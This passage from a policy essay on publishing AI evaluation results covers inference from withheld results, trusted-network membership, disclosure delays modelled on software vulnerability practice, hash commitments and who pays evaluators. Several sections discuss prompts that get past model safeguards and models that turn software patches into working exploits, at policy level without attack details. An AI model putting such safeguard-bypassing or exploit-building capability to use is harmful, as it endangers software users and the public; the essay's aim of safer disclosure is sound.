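2. Readers now know that the silent developers have 2, 3 or 4, which averages 3. A developer with a 2 therefore publishes too.
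3. The remaining average is 3.5, so a developer with a 3 publishes.
4. Only developers with a 4 are still silent, and everyone knows what that means.

This helps customers compare products, because companies end up disclosing even when no law requires it. But when an evaluator stays silent to avoid creating a hazard, people can infer the result from the silence.

Grossman's argument depends on assumptions that often fail for AI. It works only if readers know that the developer has a result, but the developer may never have run the test, and outsiders often can't find out whether it did. The developer's statements also have to be true and easy to check, but nobody can easily check a score from a private test on a model without safeguards. Finally, the result has to take almost no effort to explain. Grossman gives the example of a doctor whose skill would take four years of medical school to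 explain to a patient, and a complicated evaluation is hard to explain for the same reason.

Readers also have to notice that a result is missing. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, study a company whose product may have a harmful effect that some customers don't know to ask about. The more of these customers there are, the less likely the company is to disclose the effect. Most people who read about a new model have never heard of a virology evaluation, so they won't wonder why part of one is missing. A specialist will, and so might a skilled attacker. Withholding a result can therefore leave the public unwarned while still alerting the people it was meant to keep uninformed.

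If evaluators fix each item's tier before the test, readers can infer much less from what is withheld. Suppose 20 of 100 evaluations find a dangerous capability. If the tier depends on the result, and evaluators withhold the detailed scores in all 20 dangerous cases and, for unrelated reasons, in 8 of the 80 safe ones, a reader who sees that the scores are missing can put the chance that the evaluation found a dangerous capability at 20 out of 28, or 71%. If evaluators always withhold the detailed scores, that chance stays at 20%, because the scores would be missing either way.

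By contrast, evaluators should commit to publishing the main finding, whatever it is, because people need the warning. Gaps in the rest of the report then matter less, because the withheld material mostly repeats that finding.

An evaluator could write its list of tiers when it preregisters the test and leave a copy with an outside body, so that it can't quietly change the list later. A weakness that nobody expected is harder to handle. The evaluator could put the same sentence in every report, such as "We send any unfixed weaknesses to the developer and do not describe them here." If the sentence appears even when there are no weaknesses, an attacker can't infer from it that any exist.

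A disclosure rule that doesn't depend on the result has to be safe for the worst likely result, so evaluators will sometimes withhold details that turn out to be harmless. Withholding them does the most harm when a developer says its model is safe and outsiders want proof. A confidential panel like the one proposed for NeurIPS would help, provided it reviews the full evidence every time. If it saw only the dangerous cases, a review would itself reveal that the result was dangerous.

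### Who gets into the trusted network

The Frontier Model Forum lists the kinds of organisation that might belong to a trusted network, but doesn't say who decides which ones get in. It names itself as an example of a network through which evaluators could share private datasets. The Forum's members are AI developers, and a company shouldn't have a say over whether its competitors get safety information, even if sharing through the Forum would be convenient.

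Keeping a network small reduces the risk of leaks. If each member has a 1% chance of leaking in a given year, and leaks are independent, a network of 10 has about a 10% chance of at least one leak (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and a network of 50 has about a 39% chance. Some members are also much better at protecting secrets than others. These are reasons to send each item only to the members who need it, but not to reserve the whole network for the biggest companies.

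Small developers lose the most from exclusion. Without detailed threat models and good elicitation methods, they are more likely to underestimate what their models can do, and to release one they would have held back after a better test. They also have to pay to develop tests that larger rivals get from each other. An evaluator could solve part of this problem by running its private test on a small developer's model and sending back the score and the weaknesses it found, without revealing the questions.

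Other countries have a similar complaint. An outbreak caused with the help of an American model wouldn't stay in America, and a government that gets only the public report may have little idea what to prepare for. Thurnherr argues that sharing results also benefits the countries that share them. Other institutes can contribute research instead of repeating it, and a common view of the risks makes developers less likely to move to wherever the rules are weakest. But a leak could help a rival state catch up, or lead developers to stop trusting the institutes. Some duplication also has a small benefit, because institutes that all use the same methods may make the same mistakes.

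Nationality and size are poor guides to what a recipient would do with the information and whether it can keep it safe. ISED would limit hazardous datasets to vetted recipients with a legitimate need to know. Vishwarupe and colleagues set more specific rules for their panel. Academics can't have had funding from a leading AI developer in the past 24 months, and all members must step aside if they have written a paper with the authors in the past five years. Members read the evidence in a secure environment where access is logged and local copies are banned.

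The funding and co-authorship rules suit people who judge a claim, but would be too strict for a network that exists partly to help developers. The security rules would work for both. A body that no developer controls could apply them, publish its criteria, and give rejected applicants written reasons and a right of appeal. A country or company that fails on security could still have the evaluation standards and testing software, which Thurnherr would share with the whole international network anyway. It could reapply once it has fixed the problem.

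## Setting the length of a publication delay

After deciding who may see each part of a result, an evaluator must decide how long everyone else has to wait. How the delay ends matters as much as its length, because it determines whether the developer gains anything by stalling.

### How a delay can end

A fixed delay ends on a date set in advance, such as 90 days after the evaluator sends its report to the developer. Everyone can plan around the date, but it may turn out to be a poor choice. If the developer fixes the problem in a week, the public waits another 83 days unnecessarily.

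An event-based delay ends when something makes the information safer or more useful, usually a fix or the model's launch. This matches the reason for the delay more closely, but the developer controls both events. If it cancels the launch or decides that the weakness isn't worth fixing, the delay never ends. The two sides may also disagree about whether the event has happened. For example, a developer might announce a fix that blocks one phrasing of a dangerous request but not another.

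An open-ended hold has no set date or event that ends it. The 2026 halt on US government results, covered in a later section, is an example. Such a hold can make sense for a few days while an evaluator works out how dangerous a finding is. After that, it mainly spares whoever is withholding the results from having to justify the delay, because they face no deadline to publish or explain why not.

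The evaluator can avoid most of these problems by publishing after a fix or after 90 days, whichever comes first.

### Why a default date changes the developer's incentives

A developer that must approve publication can stall without refusing, as it can in a factual review with no deadline. If the report instead comes out on a set date unless someone intervenes, the developer has to ask for extra time and give a reason. It also knows how long it has to fix the problem before its customers read about it.

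Software security has dealt with the same problem for decades. A researcher who finds a flaw can tell the vendor (the company that makes the software) privately, but the vendor may be slow to fix it. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models the choice of deadline. A social planner, who wants to minimise the total cost to society, sets a protected period, T, before the flaw becomes public. The vendor then chooses when to release its patch, τ. A rushed patch costs more to develop. Users lose money to attacks until they have the patch, and lose it faster once the flaw is public. The planner counts all of those losses, but the vendor counts only the share, λ, that it bears itself, for example through lost customers.

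Because the vendor ignores part of the harm, it typically patches later than would be best for society. Arora and colleagues conclude that the planner should shorten the protected period to make the vendor patch sooner, and that the vendor will sometimes release its patch exactly when the period ends.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a patch costs $8.1 million divided by the number of days the vendor spends on it, so a 90-day patch costs $90,000. Attacks cost users $1,000 a day while the flaw is secret and $9,000 a day once it is public. The vendor bears a quarter of these losses.

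| Protected period | Vendor patches on | Development cost | Users' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (immediate disclosure) | Day 60 | $135,000 | $540,000 | $675,000 |
| 30 days | Day 60 | $135,000 | $300,000 | $435,000 |
| 90 days | Day 90 | $90,000 | $90,000 | $180,000 |
| Unlimited | Day 180 | $45,000 | $180,000 | $225,000 |

With unlimited time, the vendor waits until day 180 to patch, because until then each extra day saves it more than the $250 it loses to attacks. With a 90-day deadline, it patches on day 90, because one more day would save it about $1,000 in development but cost it $2,250 once the flaw is public. A 30-day deadline is worse than no deadline, because the vendor still needs 60 days to patch and attackers have the details for the last 30.

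The vendor's share of the harm may well be smaller in AI, since the victims of an AI-assisted attack are often not the developer's customers. If the share in this example falls from a quarter to a sixteenth, the vendor takes 120 days to fix the flaw, even if it becomes public sooner. A 90-day deadline would then leave users exposed for a month, and the best deadline becomes 120 days. So an evaluator can't make up for a developer's indifference just by shortening the deadline. Fines or legal liability would help more, because they raise the developer's share of the harm.

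*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010) tests whether vendors respond to disclosure. Once a flaw is public, a vendor that hasn't yet released a patch is nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment as it was before. If the chance went from 1% a day to 2.5% a day, the average wait would fall from 100 days to 40. The study didn't assign disclosure at random, so other differences between the flaws could explain some of the increase. It also measures what vendors do after disclosure, whereas a deadline is meant to make them act beforehand.

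### Google's 90-day deadline

The best evidence on deadlines comes from Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software and last updated its policy page in July 2025. For more than a decade its researchers had tried letting vendors choose the timetable. Many fixes took over six months, and vendors left some flaws unfixed. The team now publishes the technical details on this schedule:

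| What happens | When the details become public |
|---|---|
| The vendor releases a fix by day 90 | 30 days after the fix |
| The vendor commits to a fix by day 104 and delivers it | By day 120 |
| The vendor has no fix by day 90 and none due within 14 days | Day 90 |
| The vendor says it won't fix the flaw | Straight away |
| Attackers are already using the flaw | A 7-day deadline replaces the 90-day one |

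The 30 days after a fix give users time to install it. The 90-day rule was still in force in November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed flaws the team had reported to Apple on 30 October with a deadline of 28 January.

Vendors nearly always meet the deadline. Of 1,927 flaws that Project Zero reported after introducing the 14-day grace period in 2015, vendors fixed 1,629 (85%) within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period. The team published the other 60 (3%) without a fix. It has granted longer extensions in 10 of 2,103 cases, and it lists every one. The longest gave vendors 216 days in total for Spectre and Meltdown, a group of flaws in processor chips. The deadline works partly because extensions are rare, since a vendor that expects extra time will plan to use it.

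These numbers don't prove that the deadline caused the improvement, because vendors may have become faster anyway. Google also acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of reports without a deadline, so part of the gain may have come from postponing other fixes. If every researcher set a deadline, some of that advantage would disappear.

In 2025 Google began a trial in which it announces flaw reports within about a week of sending them. The announcement names the vendor, the product and the deadline but gives no technical details. Willis (2025) explains that a fix often passes from the maker of a component to another company, which must build it into a product before users are safe. An early notice lets that second company prepare. AI evaluators could publish a nearly identical notice, such as "We sent the developer a report on its model's biology skills on 1 March and will publish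 by 30 May." Readers would then notice if nothing appeared on 30 May. The evaluator should make such an announcement after every test, or readers will treat the announcement as bad news.

Careful organisations still disagree about when to publish. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update, but it made an exception in 2026 because of the intense interest in flaws found with AI (*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026).

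AI is also making the old timings less reliable. A patch shows attackers what was wrong, and models can now turn patches into working attacks, so keeping the details private after a fix gives slow updaters less protection than it used to. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 Firefox patches, and the model built 8 working exploits by itself. It also built 8 complete attacks from 21 Windows kernel patches without access to the source code. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned Firefox fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

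Vendors also have more flaws to fix. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) counts about 1,500 serious flaws disclosed by 21 organisations in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. This extra work is a reason to lengthen the 90 days, although attackers' greater speed is a reason to shorten them.

### Where the comparison with software fails

If an AI model finds a flaw in real software during a test, the evaluator can follow the rules for disclosing software vulnerabilities. Those rules fit other kinds of findings less well.

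A weakness in a model's safeguards only partly resembles a software vulnerability. When a developer runs the model on its own servers, it can update the model for everyone at once, so users don't need 30 days to install a fix. But people who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep the old version indefinitely, so releasing a fix doesn't remove the weakness from their copies.

Publishing an unfixed weakness in a model is also riskier than publishing an unfixed software bug. Google's Project Zero argues that publishing its unfixed bugs helps attackers very little, because an attack usually needs several bugs, and anyone skilled enough to find and exploit the others could probably have attacked without Google's help. A prompt that beats a model's safeguards is closer to the easily exploited bugs that, by Google's account, opportunistic attackers wait for. The evaluator should therefore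 keep the prompt private even after the deadline passes and publish the rest of the finding, since that still embarrasses the developer, which is the deadline's main purpose.

The comparison fails almost completely for capabilities. A developer can add safeguards, limit access or postpone a launch, but it often can't remove a model's ability to break into a network without making the model worse at ordinary programming. Even if it could, another company's model would probably reach the same level soon. A delay that lasts until somebody fixes the capability therefore has no definite end.

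In the model by Arora and colleagues, a vendor that couldn't patch at any price would not respond to a deadline, and earlier disclosure would only add to users' losses. The case for publishing a capability result therefore depends on what everyone else does with it. Companies can patch faster, police can watch for new kinds of crime, and legislators can write rules. The nearest parallel in the paper is an extension in which some users, once they know about a flaw, can work around it, for example by switching off the vulnerable feature. This favours a shorter protected period.

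Defenders also need the information early, whereas only the vendor can patch a software flaw. Project Zero normally refuses to give its reports to other affected organisations in advance, because it has seen such arrangements lead to more leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. An evaluator that briefs defenders during a delay should expect the same problems, which are likely to get worse if the delay is longer or more people are briefed.

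### The Frontier Model Forum's 12 months

The main published time limit for AI evaluation results is the Frontier Model Forum's example of 12 months. After that, evaluators may share a weakness more widely even if the developer hasn't fixed it. This structure is right because it prevents a developer from keeping the information private for ever by failing to act.

However, the provision permits wider sharing without requiring it, and "more widely" could mean the trusted network and not the public. It doesn't specify when the 12 months begin or explain the choice of 12 months. The same guidance also says that evaluators shouldn't publicly disclose findings that point to an exploitable weakness until it is fixed, and it sets no time limit. Together, these passages seem to allow an evaluator to tell the trusted network about an unfixed weakness after a year, while the public may never hear of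 it.

The Forum also lets evaluators warn the trusted network earlier that a model can be exploited, provided they don't identify the model or the method. These warnings resemble Google's early notices, but they put little pressure on anyone because they aren't public and don't name the developer.

An evaluator can reasonably wait twelve months before publishing a working prompt or technique that gets past a model's safeguards. By then the developer has probably replaced the model, though the evaluator should still check that the prompt or technique fails on newer ones. Twelve months is much too long to withhold a finding that a model has crossed a danger threshold.

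### What waiting costs

AI changes quickly enough that a delayed result can mislead people when it appears. One common measure of progress is the task horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that a model completes in half of its attempts. If the horizon of the best models doubles every four months (about 122 days), it grows by a factor of 2^(d/122) during a delay of d days.

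| Delay | Growth in task horizon | Rise in Epoch's index | Warning left if open-weight models are 4 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.2-fold | 1.2 points | 3 months |
| 90 days | 1.7-fold | 3.5 points | 1 month |
| 12 months | 8-fold | 14 points | None; the report is 8 months late |

Suppose a report finds that the best model can complete half of all four-hour tasks. After a 12-month delay, the best model would complete half of all 32-hour tasks. The report would still be correct about the model it tested, but anyone who read it as current would greatly underestimate what the best model can do. Completing tasks eight times as long doesn't make a model eight times as dangerous, though, since most of these tasks come from software work and some dangerous jobs are short.

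The result depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. If the horizon doubled every seven months, it would grow about 3.3-fold in a year. The choice of measure also matters. The top score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. Linear growth on one scale can be exponential on another, so an evaluator can't tell from either figure how fast a particular danger is increasing.

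The last column is more useful for setting a delay. Epoch AI found that between January and late May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. Once an open-weight model catches up, anyone can download it and strip out its safeguards. If defenders first hear about a capability four months after a closed model launches with it, they may have no time left to prepare before an open-weight model has it too.

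The four-month lag is an average across many skills, and Epoch's method favours open models because it counts an open model as having caught up when the older closed model isn't significantly better. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months. Epoch says the true gap may be even larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies don't always release their best models.

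In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were 6 to 7 months behind the frontier in cyber abilities, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. UK AISI had earlier estimated a gap of 4 to 7 months using GLM-5.2, down from an earlier range of 6 to 10 months. If the lag is six months, a 90-day publication delay leaves defenders about three months to prepare before open models catch up. Neither estimate applies to biology, where open models could be further behind or closer.

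Epoch AI has also measured how long each model stays at the top of its index. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead had changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay was about seven weeks. A report published after 90 days will therefore usually describe a model that has lost the lead. After 12 months it almost certainly will, since Epoch AI found that no model since GPT-4 had led for much more than three months. But a model that has lost the lead can still be used and can still do harm, and the new leader may be only slightly better. The seven-week median is a reason to publish quickly for buyers comparing products, but it is little help in estimating how long attackers need.

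A developer can also give defenders time by publishing a model's evaluation results before releasing the model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3's hacking scores in August but held back the downloadable files for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. A few security partners could use the model during that time. Two weeks isn't long to prepare for a model that can build attacks for $1,000, but the announcement did give everyone advance notice.

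### Fixing a result now and revealing it later

A long delay gives people time to change a report. The developer may push for softer wording, or the evaluator may quietly drop a prediction that turned out to be wrong. A cryptographic commitment makes such changes detectable without revealing the report early.

It relies on a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same file always produces the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different file that produces it. The evaluator proceeds as follows:

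1. Finish the report and add a long random string to the file.
2. Compute the hash and post it publicly, with the name of the test and the date on which the report will appear.
3. On that date, publish the whole file, including the random string. Anyone can compute the hash again and compare.

Security researchers already use this method. The commenter tptacek, in an online discussion of Google's *Policy and Disclosure* changes, describes the classic version, in which a researcher announces a serious flaw in a named product and includes a hash of the report.

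The random string stops people from guessing the contents. If the file held only a score out of 200, a reader could hash all 201 possible scores and see which one matched.

Redactions need planning because changing a single character changes the hash. If the evaluator commits to a full report and later removes a paragraph, readers can't check the rest against the original hash. The evaluator should instead commit separately to the headline result, the methods and the transcripts, each with its own random string. It can then publish the headline result after a month and keep the transcripts private permanently. It could also make one commitment before the developer's factual review and another after it, so that an auditor with both files could see what the review changed.

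A commitment proves only that a particular file existed when the evaluator posted its hash, and only if the evaluator couldn't have backdated the post. It doesn't show that the score is right, that the testers made a serious effort or that they ran the test at all. The evaluator could also commit to two reports, one saying the model passed and one saying it failed, and later reveal whichever is convenient. A public, numbered list with one set of commitments per test makes this harder.

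A hash also does not guarantee that the evaluator will publish. If the evaluator deletes the file, its contents cannot be recovered from the 64-character hash. The evaluator can reduce this risk by giving a copy to an outside body with instructions to release it on the agreed date.

### Choosing the start, length and exceptions

The evaluator and the developer should settle the delay before testing begins, when neither knows whether the result will be embarrassing.

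1. Start the clock on a date that the developer can't move. The day the evaluator sends its report works well, with a backstop of 30 days after the last test run in case the writing drags on. The evaluator should announce the start and end dates within a week.
2. Name the protective step that the delay allows, and estimate how long it will take. If nobody can name one, publish now.
3. For anything that defenders need to know, subtract the time they need from the time before attackers are likely to have the same ability. If open-weight models are six months behind and companies need four months to prepare, the longest sensible delay is two months. If the lag is only four months, there should be no delay.
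4. List the events that end the delay early. These should include the model's launch (for the headline result), a fix that the evaluator has confirmed, a leak, and evidence that attackers already know. The delay should also end if the developer quotes the result in public, since it shouldn't be able to advertise the good half of a report while the rest is secret.
5. Name someone other than the developer who can extend the delay. That person should do so only once, for a stated number of days, and publish the reason. Anyone who earns money from selling early access, which a later section covers, should have no say.

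The defaults below are judgements based on the figures above, and no one has tested them on AI results.

| Part of the result | Default delay | What happens if the date arrives without a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Headline score, model already on sale | None | Not applicable |
| Headline score, unreleased model | Until launch or 60 days, whichever is sooner | Publish |
| Weakness in safeguards | Until a confirmed fix or 90 days, whichever is sooner | Publish the weakness and its success rate, but not the prompt |
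| Flaw in real software | 90 days, plus 30 after a timely fix | Publish the details |
| Elicitation techniques and hazardous transcripts | Review after 12 months | Renew for a fixed period, with a published reason |

Suppose an evaluator sends its report to a developer on 1 March 2027. The model goes on sale on 20 March, so the headline score comes out that day, with a note that the evaluator has found a weakness in the safeguards. The publication deadline for the weakness is 30 May. On 25 May the developer asks for another 60 days. The independent reviewer sees that a fix is in testing and allows 14 days, which moves the deadline to 13 June. The developer releases the fix on 8 June, but the evaluator finds that a slightly reworded prompt still works in 9 of 20 attempts. On 13 June the evaluator publishes that figure, says that the fix was incomplete, and keeps the original and reworded prompts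 private.

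## Charging fees to recover the cost of evaluation

Readers usually pay nothing for published tests of advanced models. An evaluator could charge them for access instead of relying on donors, governments or AI companies, but the fees would have to cover the high cost of testing.

### What an evaluation costs

Expert labour can be the biggest expense, though evaluators rarely publish a figure for it. To set a human baseline for RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research skills, experts made 71 attempts at its seven tasks, with a limit of eight hours per attempt. That is up to 568 hours of work, or about $57,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that renting the processors for one pass by an AI model costs $140 to $840.

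Grading may also need experts. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a rival mathematics test, First Proof, in which thirty referees assessed 39 submissions, with two or three referees per submission. The organisers must repeat this grading for every new system.

FrontierMath Erdős avoids the expense by using software to grade answers. The test has 68 unsolved problems posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and a model must write its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Building the test still took skilled work. Bloom, who runs a catalogue of Erdős problems, chose the 68 from 652 open ones and reviewed the formal statements that Epoch AI had to produce itself. An open library maintained by Google DeepMind already contained most of the other statements, so an evaluator without that library would have paid more.

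A test can also stop being useful before fees have covered the cost of building it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of its 68 problems by 29 October 2026, about two months after Bloom and Epoch AI assembled them. Later models may learn those solutions in training. If a test costs $100,000 to build and the evaluator uses it on ten models, construction adds $10,000 to the cost of each evaluation. If the answers leak after four models, it adds $25,000.

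The computing cost of an evaluation is easier to estimate. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results, from September, for five models that each got one attempt at every problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. Epoch AI puts the cost of the benchmark run at roughly $20,000, which is about what 68 attempts at $300 would cost for one model.

The real bill was higher because OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices yet, so Epoch AI's software used an older model's prices, which were about half as much. Adamczewski and Bloom later calculated that the attempts that hit the $300 limit had really cost $545 to $572 each. That would make Astra's run cost about $37,000, and the run for all five models about $120,000. An evaluator that had sold the results in advance for a fee based on the $300 limit would have lost money.

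Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups, and the model solved three more problems. Computing for all of Astra's attempts cost more than $220,000, most of it spent on finding out whether the model could beat its official score. None of these figures includes salaries.

Other tests are cheaper, but costs vary enormously. All the figures below except the one for FrontierMath Erdős come from Hugging Face:

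| Test | One evaluation | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | One agent, 50 software problems | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | One agent, a set of general assistant tasks | $8 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | One agent, 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | One agent, 20 research papers to replicate | About $9,500 |
| FrontierMath Erdős | One model, 68 problems | About $20,000 at the intended limit |
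| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | 9 models on 9 benchmarks | About $40,000 |

Spending more doesn't reliably produce a better result. On a test of web browsing, one agent scored 40% for $1,577, and another scored 42% for $171. If an evaluator can pass on whatever it spends, it has little reason to look for the cheaper agent. A cost-recovery scheme should therefore fix the budget before testing starts, with a reserve for unexpected costs like Astra's prices.

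Repeating a test is expensive as well. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) paid about $40,000 for the 21,730 runs in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, or less than $2 a run. But they ran each combination of model and benchmark only once, and Hugging Face estimates that running each one eight times would raise the bill to about $320,000. Repeated runs can change the results. On one customer-service test, performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed eight times in a row.

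Evaluators can save money by dropping tasks that add little information. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800 in fees to model providers. Using only tasks of medium difficulty cuts the number needed by a factor of 2 to 3.5 and still ranks the agents in nearly the same order. However, this method would be poorly suited to testing dangerous capabilities, because the hardest tasks are often the ones that matter.

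Security is the last major expense, and it continues between tests. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security, though it gives no figure. An evaluator with unreleased models or hazardous transcripts on its servers can't skip this expense to keep its fees down.

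### What a uniform fee wastes

Nearly all the costs of an evaluation are the same whether ten people read the result or ten thousand. Society gains whenever another reader benefits, so the best price is zero. But at that price the evaluator earns nothing to cover its costs, and may never run the test.

Suppose an evaluation costs $220,000, and its result would be worth $3,000 to each of 100 firms and $100 to each of 1,000 researchers. The total value is $400,000, so the evaluation is worth doing.

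No single fee both recovers the cost and keeps the researchers as buyers. At $100, everybody buys, but the evaluator takes in $110,000, half of the $220,000 it needs. Dividing the cost among all 1,100 readers gives a fee of $200, but the researchers won't pay that much, and the firms bring in only $20,000. The lowest single fee that recovers the cost is $2,200, which only the firms pay.

| Arrangement | Value to readers | Cost | Net gain |
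|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays $2,200 | $300,000 | $220,000 | $80,000 |
| Firms pay $2,200, researchers pay nothing | $400,000 | $220,000 | $180,000 |
| No evaluation | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The uniform fee eliminates $100,000 of research value without raising any extra money. Exempting the researchers costs the evaluator nothing, because they would not have paid the fee.

The true loss is probably larger, because the $100 is only what the result is worth to each researcher and leaves out what everyone else gains if one of them finds a mistake in it. Some of those shut out by a paywall will also run the test again themselves, adding to the spending on duplicate tests. Hugging Face complains that developers, academics, auditors and journalists already pay separately for overlapping tests, partly because the detailed results are rarely available in a reusable form.

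Exempting researchers from the fee works only if firms can't pass themselves off as researchers. Each firm would save $2,200 by doing so, and every firm that gets away with it raises the fee for the rest. If 26 firms cheat, the other 74 must pay $2,973 each, which they would just about accept. If one more cheats, the fee for the remaining 73 rises to $3,014, which is more than the result is worth to them, so they would refuse to pay and the scheme would fail.

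Checking for a university email address would stop the simplest false claims of academic status, but many AI researchers work for companies, and some professors advise those companies. Firms can also share one copy, which the licence would need to address.

Alternatively, the evaluator can give everyone the report and charge for extras that mainly firms want, such as automatic data feeds or a test on the firm's own tasks. It then doesn't have to check who each reader is. However, it may make the free report worse in order to sell the extras. Charging for charts and spreadsheets does little harm, but readers who don't pay still need the test conditions to interpret the score.

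### What happened when Landsat images became free

Satellite images pose the same problem because they are expensive to produce and cheap to copy. The American government's Landsat programme has photographed the Earth's land surface since 1972. Before 2008, the US Geological Survey charged about $600 for an image from its newest Landsat satellite. It then made the whole archive free online.

According to *Opening the Archive* (Wulder, Masek and colleagues, 2012), the agency sold about 25,000 images in 2001, its best year under the old policy, and gave away about 2.5 million in 2010. Even at $600 an image, the 2001 sales would have earned only $15 million, far less than the price of a satellite. So the fees prevented most potential use but recovered only a small share of the programme's cost.

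The hundredfold increase in downloads exaggerates the benefit, because people take free images that they wouldn't miss much. There was also no comparison group, and internet connections, computers and the agency's own image processing all improved over the same years, which probably explains part of the increase.

On the other hand, some research is possible only when images are free. Hansen, Potapov and colleagues (2013) used about 650,000 Landsat images to map changes in the world's forests. At $600 each, the images would have cost about $390 million. AI research has similar, smaller projects, such as combining hundreds of evaluation results to measure how fast models are improving, and even a small fee per result can rule them out.

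### Who else could pay

| Who pays | Main attraction | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | The evaluator earns more by being useful to them | Shuts out people with little money |
| The developer tested | Has the money, and gains most from the model | Can take its business elsewhere after a bad result |
| All large developers, through a levy | No developer pays its own evaluator | Needs a law and a body to distribute the money |
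| Government | Results can be free, and testers can use secret information | Budgets and priorities change |
| Philanthropy | Results can be free, and money can arrive quickly | Depends on a few donors and their interests |

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, gets part of its income from readers. It publishes rankings on its website for free and sells access to data, reports and tools for building charts. In November 2026 its Pro subscription cost $417 a month for one person, if paid yearly. The company advertised this as a saving of $984 a year, which implies a price of $499 a month for those who pay monthly. Large organisations negotiate the price of their own plans, which can include custom benchmarking. The company offers no free trial, but academic institutions can ask for a discount.

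This is close to the arrangement in the invented example, where firms pay more than academics. At $5,004 a year, 44 Pro subscriptions would cover a $220,000 evaluation. A subscription also pays for many tests, so the evaluator's income doesn't depend on any one result being interesting enough to sell.

Artificial Analysis sells to organisations that sell AI as well as those that buy it, so it needs to protect its rankings from its own clients. It says that model providers can't pay for results, changes in method or a place on the site, which covers the most obvious abuses. But this policy doesn't include the share of the company's income that comes from the developers it ranks, which readers need to judge how strong the incentive to favour them is.

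LMArena, now called Arena, sells evaluations to model developers and other companies. Visitors to its site type in a question, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena uses the votes to produce a public ranking. Paying customers get a detailed evaluation based on this feedback, samples of the underlying data and a guaranteed delivery time. Arena lists no prices on its page, but promises flexible pricing for nonprofits and developers of open-weight models.

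To remain neutral, Arena promises to test all models with the same method, keep the leaderboard free and continue publishing key datasets. It also promises that a "sizable portion" of its testing will always involve publicly available and open-source models, but doesn't say how large that portion is. Zhang's *LMArena*, a profile published by the venture capital firm Contrary, reports that the company commits to releasing up to 20% of its preference data and keeps the rest for commercial products. Because 20% is a maximum, Arena could release much less and still meet this commitment.

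Zhang also points out that the easiest way for Arena to make money is to sell services to the companies it ranks. Investors valued Arena at $600 million in 2025 and will expect a return. Its costs also rise with use, because every comparison requires answers from two models. Even if Arena used the same method for everyone, paying customers could still gain other advantages, such as more chances to test privately, which a later section covers.

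### What changed when bond issuers started paying

Credit ratings offer better evidence of what happens when the assessed party pays. A rating agency judges how likely a company is to repay its bonds, which are loans that investors can trade. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while its rival Standard and Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until 1974.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, used this gap as a natural experiment. They compared both agencies' ratings of 797 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Comparing ratings of the same bond removes most differences between the issuing companies, and a change in the economy should affect both agencies.

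While S&P charged investors, its ratings were lower on average than Moody's. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed significantly from Moody's. The increase was concentrated in bonds where S&P had more to gain from pleasing the issuer: those likely to bring larger fees and those of lower credit quality. A general change in S&P's methods would not easily explain this pattern.

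The study covers only one agency's switch, and something else about S&P may have changed in 1974. It also measures S&P's ratings against Moody's, so the rise alone doesn't prove that the later ratings were less accurate. Still, the study is a good reason to expect some leniency when developers pay their evaluators.

Leniency may even be easier to hide in AI testing. A developer usually wants a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities, and an evaluator can produce one without falsifying anything, just by not trying very hard. Spending ten hours on elicitation instead of a hundred is often enough, and the evaluator can describe those ten hours truthfully in its report.

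Charging readers does not easily solve this problem, because they can copy the results and pass them on. White (2010), in *Markets: The Credit Rating Agencies*, lists the spread of photocopiers among the possible reasons rating agencies stopped relying on investors' fees. The headline score from an AI evaluation is far easier to share than a book of credit ratings.

### Paying without choosing the evaluator

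Epoch AI's experience with OpenAI shows that a developer's funding can cause trouble even when nobody alleges that it changed a score. OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath benchmark. Under the contract, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this, and got it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* admits that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know the details. The contract should have let Epoch AI name its sponsor from the start.

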